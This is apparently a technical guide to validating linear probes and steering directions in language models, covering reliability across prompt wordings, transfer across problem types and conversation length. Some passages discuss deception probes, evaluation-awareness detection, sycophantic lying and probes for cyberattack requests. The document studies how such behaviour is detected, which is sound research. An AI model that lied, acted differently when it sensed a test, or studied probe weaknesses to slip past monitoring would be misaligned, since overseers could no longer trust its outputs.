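Eρ² = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mw/k + σ²mi/n + σ²res/kn)

Here σ²m is the variance between models, σ²mw is the variance from the interaction of model and wording, σ²mi is the variance from the interaction of model and item sample, and σ²res is the residual variance. The researcher averages over k wordings and n item samples, and each source of error shrinks only with averaging over the facet that causes it.

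With invented values of 4, 16, 2 and 8 for the four variances, the coefficient comes out as follows:

| Framings | Item samples | Denominator | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 + 16 + 2 + 8 = 30 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 100 | 4 + 16 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 20.1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 + 1.6 + 2 + 0.8 = 8.4 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 + 1.6 + 0.2 + 0.08 = 5.88 | 0.68 |

A hundred item samples with one framing help much less than ten framings with one item sample, because adding item samples doesn't shrink the 16 in the denominator. Reaching the conventional target of 0.80 would take 21 framings with ten item samples each.

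The formula applies when comparing models tested on the same framings and items. To report a model's absolute score, or compare that score with one from another study, a team must also count the general effects of framings and items as error. The resulting coefficient, Φ, is never higher than Eρ².

To estimate the variances, a researcher can use an analysis of variance or a mixed model with a random term for each facet and interaction. Kishore gives R code for the mixed model, with simulated data in which language models grade 120 written requests. Agreement between repeated runs of one prompt and one grading model was 0.91 to 0.94, but the coefficient for a single run was 0.74 when differences between prompts and between models also counted as error. Five runs with the same prompt and model raised it only to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

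Kishore also built a bias toward long answers into the simulated graders. Neither the reliability coefficients nor the agreement with human graders revealed it. The bias counted as signal because every prompt and model shared it. If a direction responds to layout under every framing, that response would also count as signal.

### What the model contributes to its own score

In Noël's data for the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. With one framing and one item sample, Eρ² was 0.018 and Φ was 0.014. Eρ² would rise only to 0.021 with unlimited items and to 0.541 with unlimited framings, so adding framings alone could never bring it to 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough if the models really differed as much as the published scores suggest. A stricter analysis that treats the two kinds of framing separately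 requires 56 test framings.

The crossed analysis matters because the 36 pairs come from only 12 framings. Treating the pairs as unrelated prompts gives a coefficient of 0.629 for the full design, while the crossed analysis gives 0.257.

Noël then repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models and on OLMo-2, a family from a different developer. Qwen3 appears twice because its chat template has two versions, one of which turns on written reasoning. The Eρ² column uses one convention for all four rows, so its first value differs slightly from the 0.018 above.

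| Models | Sizes | Range of correlations | Positive | Model's share | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.99 to +0.94 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.62 to +1.00 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| Qwen3, reasoning template | 6 | −0.65 to +0.98 | 67% | 2.3% | 0.053 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.84 to +1.00 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

In every row, the correlation is positive under some framings and negative under others, and the model-by-framing variance is larger than both the between-model variance and the model-by-item variance. These effects vary a lot in magnitude across rows. For OLMo-2, the formula requires ten framings, and the score rises with size in five out of every six pairs.

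All of these numbers are imprecise because the variance between models has only three degrees of freedom with four models and five with six. Even for a simple variance of four normally distributed values, the 95% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. The table therefore can't establish that OLMo-2 is measured more reliably than Qwen2.5. But all three families show the same pattern, which is enough to conclude that one framing is a poor basis for comparing models like these.

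A low coefficient can also mean that the models hardly differ. Even a perfect thermometer would get a low coefficient in four rooms at nearly the same temperature. The coefficient therefore depends strongly on which models are compared. In Noël's comparisons across families with one framing, adding three small SmolLM2 models to the original seven raised it from 0.00002 to 0.640. Noël declines to treat 0.640 as a reliability, because the added models all have fewer than 2 billion parameters and the apparent difference between families is partly a difference in size.

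Low signal is another possible cause. Some of Noël's directions score no higher than the floor set by directions with shuffled labels, so their scores contain little signal to compare across wordings. Expressing each score relative to that floor raised the coefficient from 0.123 to 0.484 in the seven-model analysis. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models were below the floor on average, so the higher coefficient partly reflects how far models scored below an arbitrary direction. The experiment doesn't show that a direction far above its floor would be equally sensitive to framing.

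A team studying a single model can use the same method with inputs as the object of measurement. The team puts each direction's readings on a common scale, then estimates how much of their variance comes from the input and how much from the interaction between input and framing. These estimates are more direct evidence about whether readings keep their meaning than any comparison of AUROCs across models, but Noël doesn't report them.

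### Shared text cancels, but a framing is the contrast

Scherbakov and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They passed the same stories through three models in five formats: as raw text, after a description of the contrast, as a user's message, as an assistant's reply, and as a reply to a request that describes the contrast. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosines between directions from different formats were about 0.92 to 0.97 over 1,036 concepts. The other two models gave similar results.

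The two experiments changed different parts of the prompt. Scherbakov and colleagues added the same text to both sides of the contrast. Let p₊ and p₋ be the contributions of the two classes of story, s the contribution of the shared text, and x₊ and x₋ any change that the shared text makes to how the model processes each class. Then

v = (p₊ + s + x₊) − (p₋ + s + x₋) = (p₊ − p₋) + (x₊ − x₋)

and s disappears. In Noël's design the task is the shared text and the framings are the two classes, so v is mostly the difference between two framings. Changing a framing changes p₊ or p₋ itself. The closest equivalent for Scherbakov and colleagues would be to replace the stories, and their directions did agree less well, at about 0.87, when a different language model had written them. They also averaged activations only over story tokens, leaving out the first 50, so the added text could affect the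 direction only through its influence on later tokens.

The remaining term, x₊ − x₋, is not always small, and it appears to matter for truth directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes trained on statements alone with probes trained on the same statements under explicit instructions. Differently worded instructions gave similar directions, but these mostly had low cosines with the direction from statements alone. True and false statements received the same instruction, so the constant part of its effect canceled. A plausible explanation is that an instruction changes what the model computes about a statement, and that its exact wording matters less.

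Scherbakov and colleagues found that concepts also differ in how sensitive they are to format. The most sensitive concern how a response is produced, such as verbosity, stating assumptions and mentioning one's own training. Comforting versus tormenting and physical violence versus safety were among the least sensitive. The ranking was similar in all three model families, with a rank correlation of 0.83. A concept's rank was almost unrelated to how quickly its direction converged with more stories, so a team can't use split-half cosines to predict which directions a new format will change.

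Whether wording or content matters more also depends on how a team collects its activations. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) crossed five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions for each concept. For the concepts that were hardest to steer, the prompt pairs often gave similar directions on any one question, but the direction changed systematically from question to question. The model wrote its own answer under each prompt, and the steering direction was computed from activations on the answer tokens. Because the two answers to a question differ in content, the question's influence doesn't cancel as it does with Noël's identical tasks. A team can't predict from either result whether wording or content will matter more in its own data, so it should vary both.

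In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built directions for 36 behaviors using seven prompt types and the same samples. The prompt types placed the contrast in the answer, an instruction, worked examples or a combination of these. Directions from different types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, while resampling 200 to 500 examples within one type gave similarities above 0.99. Directions for some types were also read from a different token, so wording doesn't explain the whole difference.

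All seven types had similar average steering effects, but the choice can still matter because an average can hide differences on individual samples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a longer study of the same question, found that the effects of different prompt types on individual samples agreed much less well, and for some types they were negatively correlated.

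### Combining wordings and testing on a new one

The choice of contrast prompts can affect a probe's scores more than any other choice in building it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes with different prompt pairs, training facts, layers and token rules. Each probe compares activations on the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. In Gemma 2 9B, the prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores, while the layer explained 2.7% and the training facts 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

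Some of this variation is informative. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard prompt pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance, while a pair that describes lying under pressure gave 0.697. On a dataset of more straightforward lies, the standard pair scored 0.984 and the best specialized pair scored 0.985. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that there are several kinds of deception and that a team should match the probe to the kind it cares about. They raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797 by picking the best prompt pair for each dataset, but they chose those pairs using the test data. A single prompt pair chosen on separate samples reached 0.721.

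A team that wants one general direction can average over framings. With k framings per class, the parts specific to individual framings shrink to 1/k of their variance. Using Noël's percentages, the expected cosine between two averages built from separate sets of framings is

cos ≈ 0.273 / (0.273 + 0.714/k)

This gives 0.28 for one framing per class, 0.70 for six, 0.79 for ten and 0.90 for 24. More framings from the same source would stabilize the average but would not remove any quirk they all share.

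The better test is to leave one wording out of training and score the probe on it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fitted probes for the presence of an instruction to deceive on four wordings and scored them on a fifth, using new episodes. The scores ranged from 0.404 to 1.000, depending on the wording and the layer, so training on four wordings was enough for only some new ones. In a related experiment, the paper's scores were 0.989 to 1.000 with a random split, but 0.66 to 0.95 when no episode or wording appeared in both training and test data. A team that pools all its wordings before splitting the data would see only the higher scores.

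*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tried to keep a probe from relying on prompt format by training it on both formats for both labels. A probe trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests classified 94.5% of user requests as tests after a language model had rewritten them as benchmark questions. With both formats under both labels, the error fell to 7.2%, which shows that the probe no longer relied on benchmark layout alone. It may still have distinguished the data sources rather than detected testing, because all the deployment prompts came from one collection of user requests, all the tests came from other datasets, and the held-out examples came from the same sources. The conversational "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset and don't clearly signal a test. Checking the probe on a new source for each combination of format and label would be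 a stronger test.

### Two published claims about model size

Noël used released data to re-examine two studies of evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) measured it in 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They found that the score rises with model size, and this still held after Noël corrected for choosing the best layer.

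Noël could apply only this correction, because computing a shuffled-label floor or trying other framings would have required running all 15 models again. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS-20B and got a substantially higher score with the default one, which gives some reason to expect that presentation matters. They attribute the higher score to the developer having optimized that template. If they are right, differences between models may partly reflect how well each model's template suits the test.

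They also left out the Qwen models, whose scores didn't rise with size, and pointed to reports that these models had seen benchmark data in training. Noël found that the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones under 18 of the 36 framing pairs. Contamination is a property of the model and should appear under any framing, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of contamination, although it doesn't rule contamination out.

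Manek found a different relationship with model size. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.660 and then 0.586 in the larger two, and in Qwen2.5 it rose and then fell. Noël attributes the disagreement between the two studies to the wording of their prompts, noting that both published correlations lie within the range of the 36 pairs, but that range, −0.99 to +0.94, includes almost any correlation. The two studies also appear to have used the same contrast questions, since both describe a synthetic set of 203 and follow Nguyen and colleagues' method. Differences in the models, the chat formatting or the implementation could explain the disagreement equally well. Noël's experiment does show that wording can reverse the trend, so neither study's single contrast set is enough to generalize from.

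Manek's main claim was that the best layer in Qwen2.5 was about 96% of the way through the network in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models but only 2 to 3% of the way through in the two largest. Noël classes this result as "not identified" because resampling the test prompts moves the best layer a lot. The reported shift is larger than the typical movement from resampling, so it may be real. But Noël resampled only the test prompts for this check, and a different framing could move the best layer further.

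## Checking the direction across problem types

Rewording a prompt doesn't change the problem, so changing the type of problem is a harder test. For a truth direction fitted on statements about cities, this could mean testing it on negated statements or arithmetic, which the model may have to do something different to judge. If the readings measure truth, true statements should get higher readings than false ones in every type of problem the claim covers.

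Truth and correctness are convenient test cases because researchers can check the labels. Some studies label whether a statement in the prompt is true, and others label whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. These are different properties, so a direction for one may not measure the other.

### Building and reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix records how well a direction fitted on each problem type works on every other type:

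1. For each type, write down what counts as a positive example, and split the data into training and test sets.
2. Fit one direction per type at the layer and token position already fixed, and set its sign on its own training data.
3. Score every direction on every test set, without refitting it or changing its sign.
4. Repeat at several layers, and run a text-only classifier and shuffled labels through the same steps.

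These AUROCs are invented:

| Fitted on | Simple facts | Negated facts | Three-step sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Negated facts | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Three-step sums | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The diagonal shows whether a linear direction can separate the classes within one type. Scores in the third column are low throughout, including 0.56 on the diagonal, so the failures there are little evidence about transfer. In the second column, a direction fitted on negated facts scores 0.98, which shows that the classes are linearly separable. A direction fitted on simple facts scores 0.04 there because it reverses the classes.

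Each score should be compared with the diagonal score in its column, because some types are easier than others. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted a direction on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to predict whether a model would answer correctly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the direction scored 0.758 on new TriviaQA questions and 0.842 on questions about which country a city is in. The higher score doesn't mean the direction fits city questions better than trivia.

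The cells of a matrix also aren't independent, since each direction fills a whole row. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares 92 cells that pair tasks with the same type of reasoning against 508 that pair different types. Its significance test accounts for this dependence by shuffling the type labels across the 25 tasks instead of treating the 600 cells as separate observations. None of 100,000 shuffles gave a difference between the two groups as large as the real one.

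### Reversed readings

An AUROC of 0.5 off the diagonal means that the readings don't rank either class above the other in that problem type. An AUROC near 0 is worse for a measurement, because nearly every false statement reads as more true than nearly every true one. The readings still look well separated, so a user couldn't detect the error from the readings alone.

Common summaries hide this. Suppose that a direction gives true affirmative statements a reading of +1 and false ones −1, and does the opposite for negated statements:

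| Summary | Value | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for each type | 1 and 0 | The reading reverses under negation |
| Average distance of the AUROC from 0.5 | 0.5, the maximum | The direction works perfectly |
| AUROC with both types pooled equally | 0.5 | The direction contains no information |

Accuracy can mislead on a new problem type, because a direction may still rank examples correctly while all its readings shift past the threshold. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, correctness probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their margin over a constant guess when tested on other datasets, but the average margin for a Gemma model turned negative. Either reversed readings or a misplaced threshold could explain the negative margin, and signed AUROCs would distinguish the two.

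A low AUROC, like a high one, should be compared with the AUROCs of random directions. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) tested a transferred probe on a small matched set and got AUROCs of 0.22 and 0.18 at two layers, significantly below chance by the usual test. But random directions scored from 0.09 to 0.91 at one layer of the model, with similarly wide ranges elsewhere. The probe's low scores were within the random range for their layers, so they are not evidence of a systematic reversal.

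Surface text can also cause a reversal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on word sequences alone and compared their transfer with Marks and Tegmark's published truth probes. These are accuracies, so 0.5 is chance:

| Fitted on | Tested on | Text only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Both comparisons | Spanish vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

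A text-only classifier can learn that a "larger than" statement is usually true if a big number comes first, but this rule is wrong for "smaller than". A crude cue like this would therefore produce the reversal seen in the 13-billion-parameter model. The transfer to Spanish vocabulary is much stronger evidence for a truth direction, because the text-only classifier performs at chance there.

### Why negation reverses some layers and not others

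*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* fitted probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes fitted on simple facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France", were nearly perfect on new facts of the same kind from layer 4 onward. On negated facts, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 at layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds well.

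A simple model explains this pattern. Suppose that truth contributes a vector g to the activation whatever the sentence's form, and another vector q that changes sign under negation. Measured from the average for each sentence form, the activations are

affirmative: true = g + q, false = −(g + q)

negated: true = g − q, false = −(g − q)

A difference of means fitted on affirmative statements is v = 2(g + q). The gap between true and false negated statements along v, before dividing by the length of v, is

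2(g − q) · 2(g + q) = 4(|g|² − |q|²)

The reading reverses if q is longer than g, vanishes if they are equally long, and keeps its meaning if g is longer. *Testing the Limits* measured how much of the truth-related variance each part explains. At layer 7, the part that flips (q) explained about 0.38 and the stable part (g) about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and by the middle layers the stable part dominated. The formula is only approximate here because the paper used logistic regression, but it predicts both the reversal and the recovery.

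The paper concludes that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, meaning whether the sentence contains "not". Polarity alone couldn't separate true from false affirmative statements, since they all have the same polarity. The feature Marks and Tegmark suggested, whether the two names belong together, describes q better.

A rule that chooses the earliest layer with the highest score on the contrast set could pick one of the reversed layers, because those layers already separate simple facts almost perfectly. The data used to choose the layer should therefore include at least one problem type that can reveal a reversal.

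Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report more favorable evidence in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. By their standard, the probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

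A direction passed on a topic if its AUROC was above 0.5, which would happen about half the time even if the direction carried no information. If the topics were independent, such a direction would pass on four or more of the six in 34% of cases, but on all six in under 2%. The results for the largest model are therefore much better evidence than those for the models in the middle. Failing on all six is equally unlikely by chance, so the smallest model's readings may well have been reversed.

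Layer choice also complicates the comparison. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, which is near the point where the two parts are equally strong. The failures on two topics may have occurred because this layer is too early, rather than because the model lacks a consistent truth direction. Comparing models would require measurements across all the layers of each one.

### From recalling facts to computing answers

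Negation changes a statement's form, but other problem types require more computation. *Testing the Limits* introduced tasks that range from single facts to counting ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities) and from one arithmetic operation to three. Probes could read truth in the early to middle layers for facts, but only much later for arithmetic and for counting over long lists. When the list had only two cities, truth was also readable early, probably because the model can check two facts without counting.

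At layer 25, the probe fitted on simple facts worked on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but much less well on long lists. Fitting a probe on a harder task didn't help. A probe fitted on two-city counting scored 0.57 on five-city counting, while one fitted on five-city counting itself scored 0.82, so the model's activations did contain the answer, but along a different direction.

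Transfer in the other direction was better, with an average AUROC of 0.96 for probes fitted on one-step sums and tested on the three simplest factual tasks. Probes fitted on two-step sums transferred weakly to those tasks when the model saw only the statement, but scored 0.96 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. A transfer matrix made under one instruction may therefore not hold under another. The harder statements were also longer, so the results don't fully separate difficulty from length.

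Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar boundary for directions that predict whether a model will answer correctly. They took the model's activations at the end of each question, before it answered, and subtracted the average for questions it would get wrong from the average for questions it would get right. The table shows the range of results across six models for directions fitted only on TriviaQA, alongside results for a classifier that used a separate model's embeddings of the question text.

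| Test questions | Direction | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The direction transferred well. The text classifier did better than the direction on TriviaQA in five of the six models, but it lost that advantage on other factual questions and mostly fell below chance on simple sums. The direction must therefore capture something about the model's processing that the question's text alone doesn't provide.

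The direction's performance on GSM8K stayed near chance no matter how many TriviaQA questions were used to compute it. The paper describes this as a difference between factual and arithmetic correctness, but the direction worked well on simple sums, so the difference seems to be between answers the model can produce at once and answers that take several steps. A model may be familiar with everything in a word problem before it starts and still make a mistake in a later step. The direction may also measure confidence more than correctness, since readings were lowest on questions that a model answered with "I don't know".

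### One truth direction or many

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. On each of seven datasets, they fitted a probe for correctness at the end of a model's answers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions transferred to one another, while those for biology and mathematics mostly did not. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5, but the cosine between the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two general-knowledge datasets, was above 0.7. The correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59.

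The title overstates these results. Random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.017, so directions with a cosine of 0.3 are far from orthogonal by comparison. Noise in the trained probes also lowers the cosines, and split-half cosines for each dataset would show by how much. The probes' failures to transfer are better evidence than the angles that the direction differs between problem types.

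A correlation of 0.59 leaves 65% of the variation in transfer unexplained. The weighted version from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which predicted transfer much better than ordinary cosine similarity, is called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · Σw₂) / √((w₁ · Σw₁)(w₂ · Σw₂))

Here w₁ is the transferred probe, w₂ is a probe fitted on the target type, and Σ is the covariance of the target type's activations. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' readings on the target data, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the measure is the correlation between the readings.

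There is a simple reason why it predicts AUROC so well. If w₂ is the best linear classifier for the target type, it is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class averages. Then Σw₂ is proportional to δ, and the measure becomes

(gap along w₁ in standard deviations) / (gap along w₂ in standard deviations)

AUROC depends on the same gap, so the two are closely related almost by definition. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) develops a theory of the relationship and confirms it in eight combinations of models, layers and concepts. The measure helps explain a failed transfer, but it can't replace the test, because fitting w₂ already requires labeled data from the target type.

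*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* concludes that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that a probe fitted on one type of truth finds a mixture of them. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well among five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They largely failed on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. But a probe fitted on all the types together did well on each.

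Part of the gap for sycophancy appeared after pretraining. Probes fitted on the other kinds of truth, excluding ethics, scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.62 in the chat version. A transfer matrix therefore applies to only one version of a model, and a team should rebuild it after further training.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) warns against concluding from such failures that sycophancy and lying use separate mechanisms. It compared the directions for sycophancy and lying in individual attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. In the 20 most important heads, the cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.43 to 0.81. For trained probes it was only about 0.1, which the paper attributes to overfitting to each task. The fitting method can therefore make two problem types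 look less related than they are.

### Global, dataset-level and local directions

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found an early case of the same problem in BERT, a language model from 2018. They looked for the sentences in each dataset that gave a neuron its highest values. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have reached a convincing but wrong account of the neuron. Random directions produced such patterns about as often as neurons did.

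They distinguish three ways in which a model can arrange a concept:

| Kind | What happens along the direction |
|---|---|
| Global | The concept becomes more common from any starting point |
| Dataset-level | The concept becomes more common only in the region that one dataset occupies |
| Local | Similar inputs form a cluster, but no direction leads to more of the concept |

To look for global directions, they divided each dataset into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs in any one dataset, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so some global directions exist. But most trends found in one dataset did not hold in all the others.

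The published percentages also imply sign reversals. In the novels and one set of Wikipedia passages, 7.4% of pairs had a steady trend in both, but only 5.9% had the same trend in both. So about one in five of the pairs with a steady trend in both had trends in opposite directions.

Truth directions can be specific to one dataset for the same reason. Azizian and colleagues plotted activations from their seven datasets and found that most tasks formed separate clusters, and that the difference between correct and incorrect answers was secondary within them. A direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in one cluster may therefore fail to do so in another.

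Clusters can also shift every reading in one type by a constant, which the AUROCs in a transfer matrix don't detect. To compare readings across types, a team should also compute the AUROC of true examples from one type against false examples from another. The right threshold for each type also depends on this shift. When Azizian and colleagues applied probes with their default threshold to a task left out of training, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. Their strictest correction reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

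### When the label changes meaning

A cell can also fail because the positive class means something else in the new problem type. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* includes a dataset in which statements come with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expects falsehoods, the dataset counts true statements as lies. A probe fitted on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary facts. A probe for literal truth would also show this reversal, because the dataset's labels are reversed.

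Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, deliberately changed which statements counted as true. They fitted a probe to separate true statements from all others, including statements about invented entities ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). Then they relabeled the statements about invented entities as true, refitted the probe on the same activations and measured the share of its judgments about true statements that changed. Across sixteen models, the share was 4.8% for city locations, 12.2% for medical uses of drugs and 40.6% for word definitions. For word definitions, the new direction was often nearly perpendicular to the old one.

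Relabeling well-known fictional statements changed at most 8.2%. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content destabilizes the representation of truth more than fiction does. But the activations never changed, so the experiment measures how much the direction depends on the researchers' definition of "true". Group sizes may also contribute. For word definitions, the 3,500 invented statements outnumbered the 2,469 true ones, so the refitted probe learned "true" mostly from invented examples. Group sizes can't explain the whole effect, because cities had a higher proportion of invented statements than drugs but were more stable. Researchers should decide how to label fiction, nonsense and unknown claims before fitting a probe, then check whether their conclusion holds under the other reasonable labeling.

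### Choosing types that could break the claim

Adding topics is not enough if they all share the same cue. *Rift* (2026) fitted probes for lying on 12 facts each from geography, science and history, and every transfer between topics had an AUROC of 1.000. *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned a surface structure common to all the lies.

The team should list the other properties that could produce the readings and, for each one, find a problem type where it and the intended property would give different readings. Negation separates the intended property from the association between two names. True statements that are improbable as text separate it from probability, and multi-step problems separate it from familiarity. The team should predict the sign of the scores under each rival explanation before computing them.

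*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) applies this idea to a difficult rival, the model's own opinion of its answer. In most data, correct answers are also the ones the model endorses. The informative cases are correct answers that it rejects and incorrect answers that it endorses. If correctness contributes a vector c and self-judgment a vector s, a direction fitted on the agreeing cases is 2(c + s). The average reading of the endorsed errors then exceeds that of the rejected correct answers by an amount proportional to

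4(|s|² − |c|²)

The negation formula also applies here, with the model's self-judgment in place of association. If wrong answers the model endorses mostly score higher along the direction than correct answers it rejects, the direction responds more to the model's opinion than to correctness. A standard test set contains too few of these cases to show the difference, so a team has to collect them and score them separately.

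Removing incidental differences from the contrast set doesn't guarantee transfer either. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, built pairs of programs that differed only in an inserted bug. On one benchmark, BigCodeBench, directions fitted on these pairs accurately separated the programs in new pairs but didn't transfer to choosing among candidate solutions written by models. Inserted bugs and models' own mistakes may be different problem types.

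### Narrowing the claim, refitting or using several directions

The response to a failed cell depends on the rest of the matrix:

| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| A type's own direction also fails | Try other layers and tokens before blaming transfer |
| A few recognizable types fail | Narrow the claim to exclude them |
| A direction fitted on mixed types works on a type left out | Use the mixed direction |
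| A mixed direction works only on the types it was fitted on | Use separate directions, or limit the claim to those types |

Narrowing the claim works only if the team can recognize the excluded problem types when using the direction. For the TriviaQA direction, "predicts correct answers to short factual questions" is a usable claim, unlike "works except where the model reasons differently," which nobody can check from the prompt. A claim about single prompts also shouldn't extend to long conversations, where factuality readings can reverse partway through.

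The important score for a mixed direction is its score on a type left out of the fitting, because it can do fairly well on every type it was fitted on even if the types share no truth direction. Suppose that seven types have perpendicular directions, and that each direction separates true from false by three standard deviations on its own type (an AUROC of 0.98) and not at all on the others. If variance is equal in every direction, the sum of the seven separates true from false on every type by 3/√7 = 1.13 standard deviations (an AUROC of 0.79). This could explain the strong joint result in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which also suggests that its general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

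Azizian and colleagues ran the stricter test, fitting probes on six datasets and testing them on a seventh. These probes did substantially worse than a probe fitted on the seventh dataset, and so did the best weighted combination of six probes that were each fitted on one of the other datasets. Six datasets may be too few, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites a study in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. A team using a grid of inputs can apply the same approach by holding out whole combinations of properties.

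Using a separate direction for each problem type is reasonable when the types differ consistently and the team knows each input's type. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) proposes three kinds of correctness: factual correctness, commonsense coherence and calibrated truthfulness. It estimates that 50 labeled examples per type are enough to find the boundaries between them. The names are tentative because two of the three kinds rest on a single benchmark each. Still, the paper found reversed transfer for commonsense sentence completion, which is a good reason not to use the factual direction there.

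Readings from separate directions no longer share a scale. A reading of 2 on the factual direction does not represent the same amount of correctness as a 2 on the arithmetic direction, even after each is divided by its standard deviation. To compare the types, a team has to calibrate each reading against a common measure, such as the observed probability of a correct answer, and test that calibration on new data from each type.

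## Checking the reading as a conversation develops

The activation at a token depends on every earlier token, so the same question and answer give different activations at the start of a chat and ten turns later. When a team validates a direction on short, isolated prompts, it tests the direction with almost no earlier text. Earlier text can change the reading through its length alone or through its topic.

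### What length alone can do

Length affects a probe's reading mostly through how the probe pools its readings of individual tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of attacks placed among large amounts of code. Averaging dilutes a cue confined to a few tokens. If 200 of a prompt's 900,000 tokens belonged to an attack, they would shift the prompt's reading by only 1/4,500 of the difference between the average reading of the attack tokens and that of the other tokens.

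Using the peak of a moving average instead, the probe missed only 1.73% of long prompts, but false alarms on ordinary long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. An attention-based probe that takes the largest rolling mean missed 3.03% and had a false alarm rate of 1.23%, although its training data also contained no long prompts. The activations in long prompts therefore still contained the information that averaging had hidden.

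Reading a single token at a fixed position avoids this dilution, so any remaining change comes from how the earlier text affects the model's processing of that token.

### Tracking a margin from turn to turn

The test for a truth direction works as follows:

1. Write yes/no questions with known answers, half of them "yes". Make one generic set and one set about the conversation's topic.
2. Fix the direction, layer and token position.
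3. After each turn, make a copy of the conversation, add a question and one of the two answers, and take the reading at the answer token. Do the same with the other answer. Discard the copies, so that the questions don't become part of the conversation.
4. Subtract the incorrect answer's reading from the correct one's, and plot each set's average by turn.
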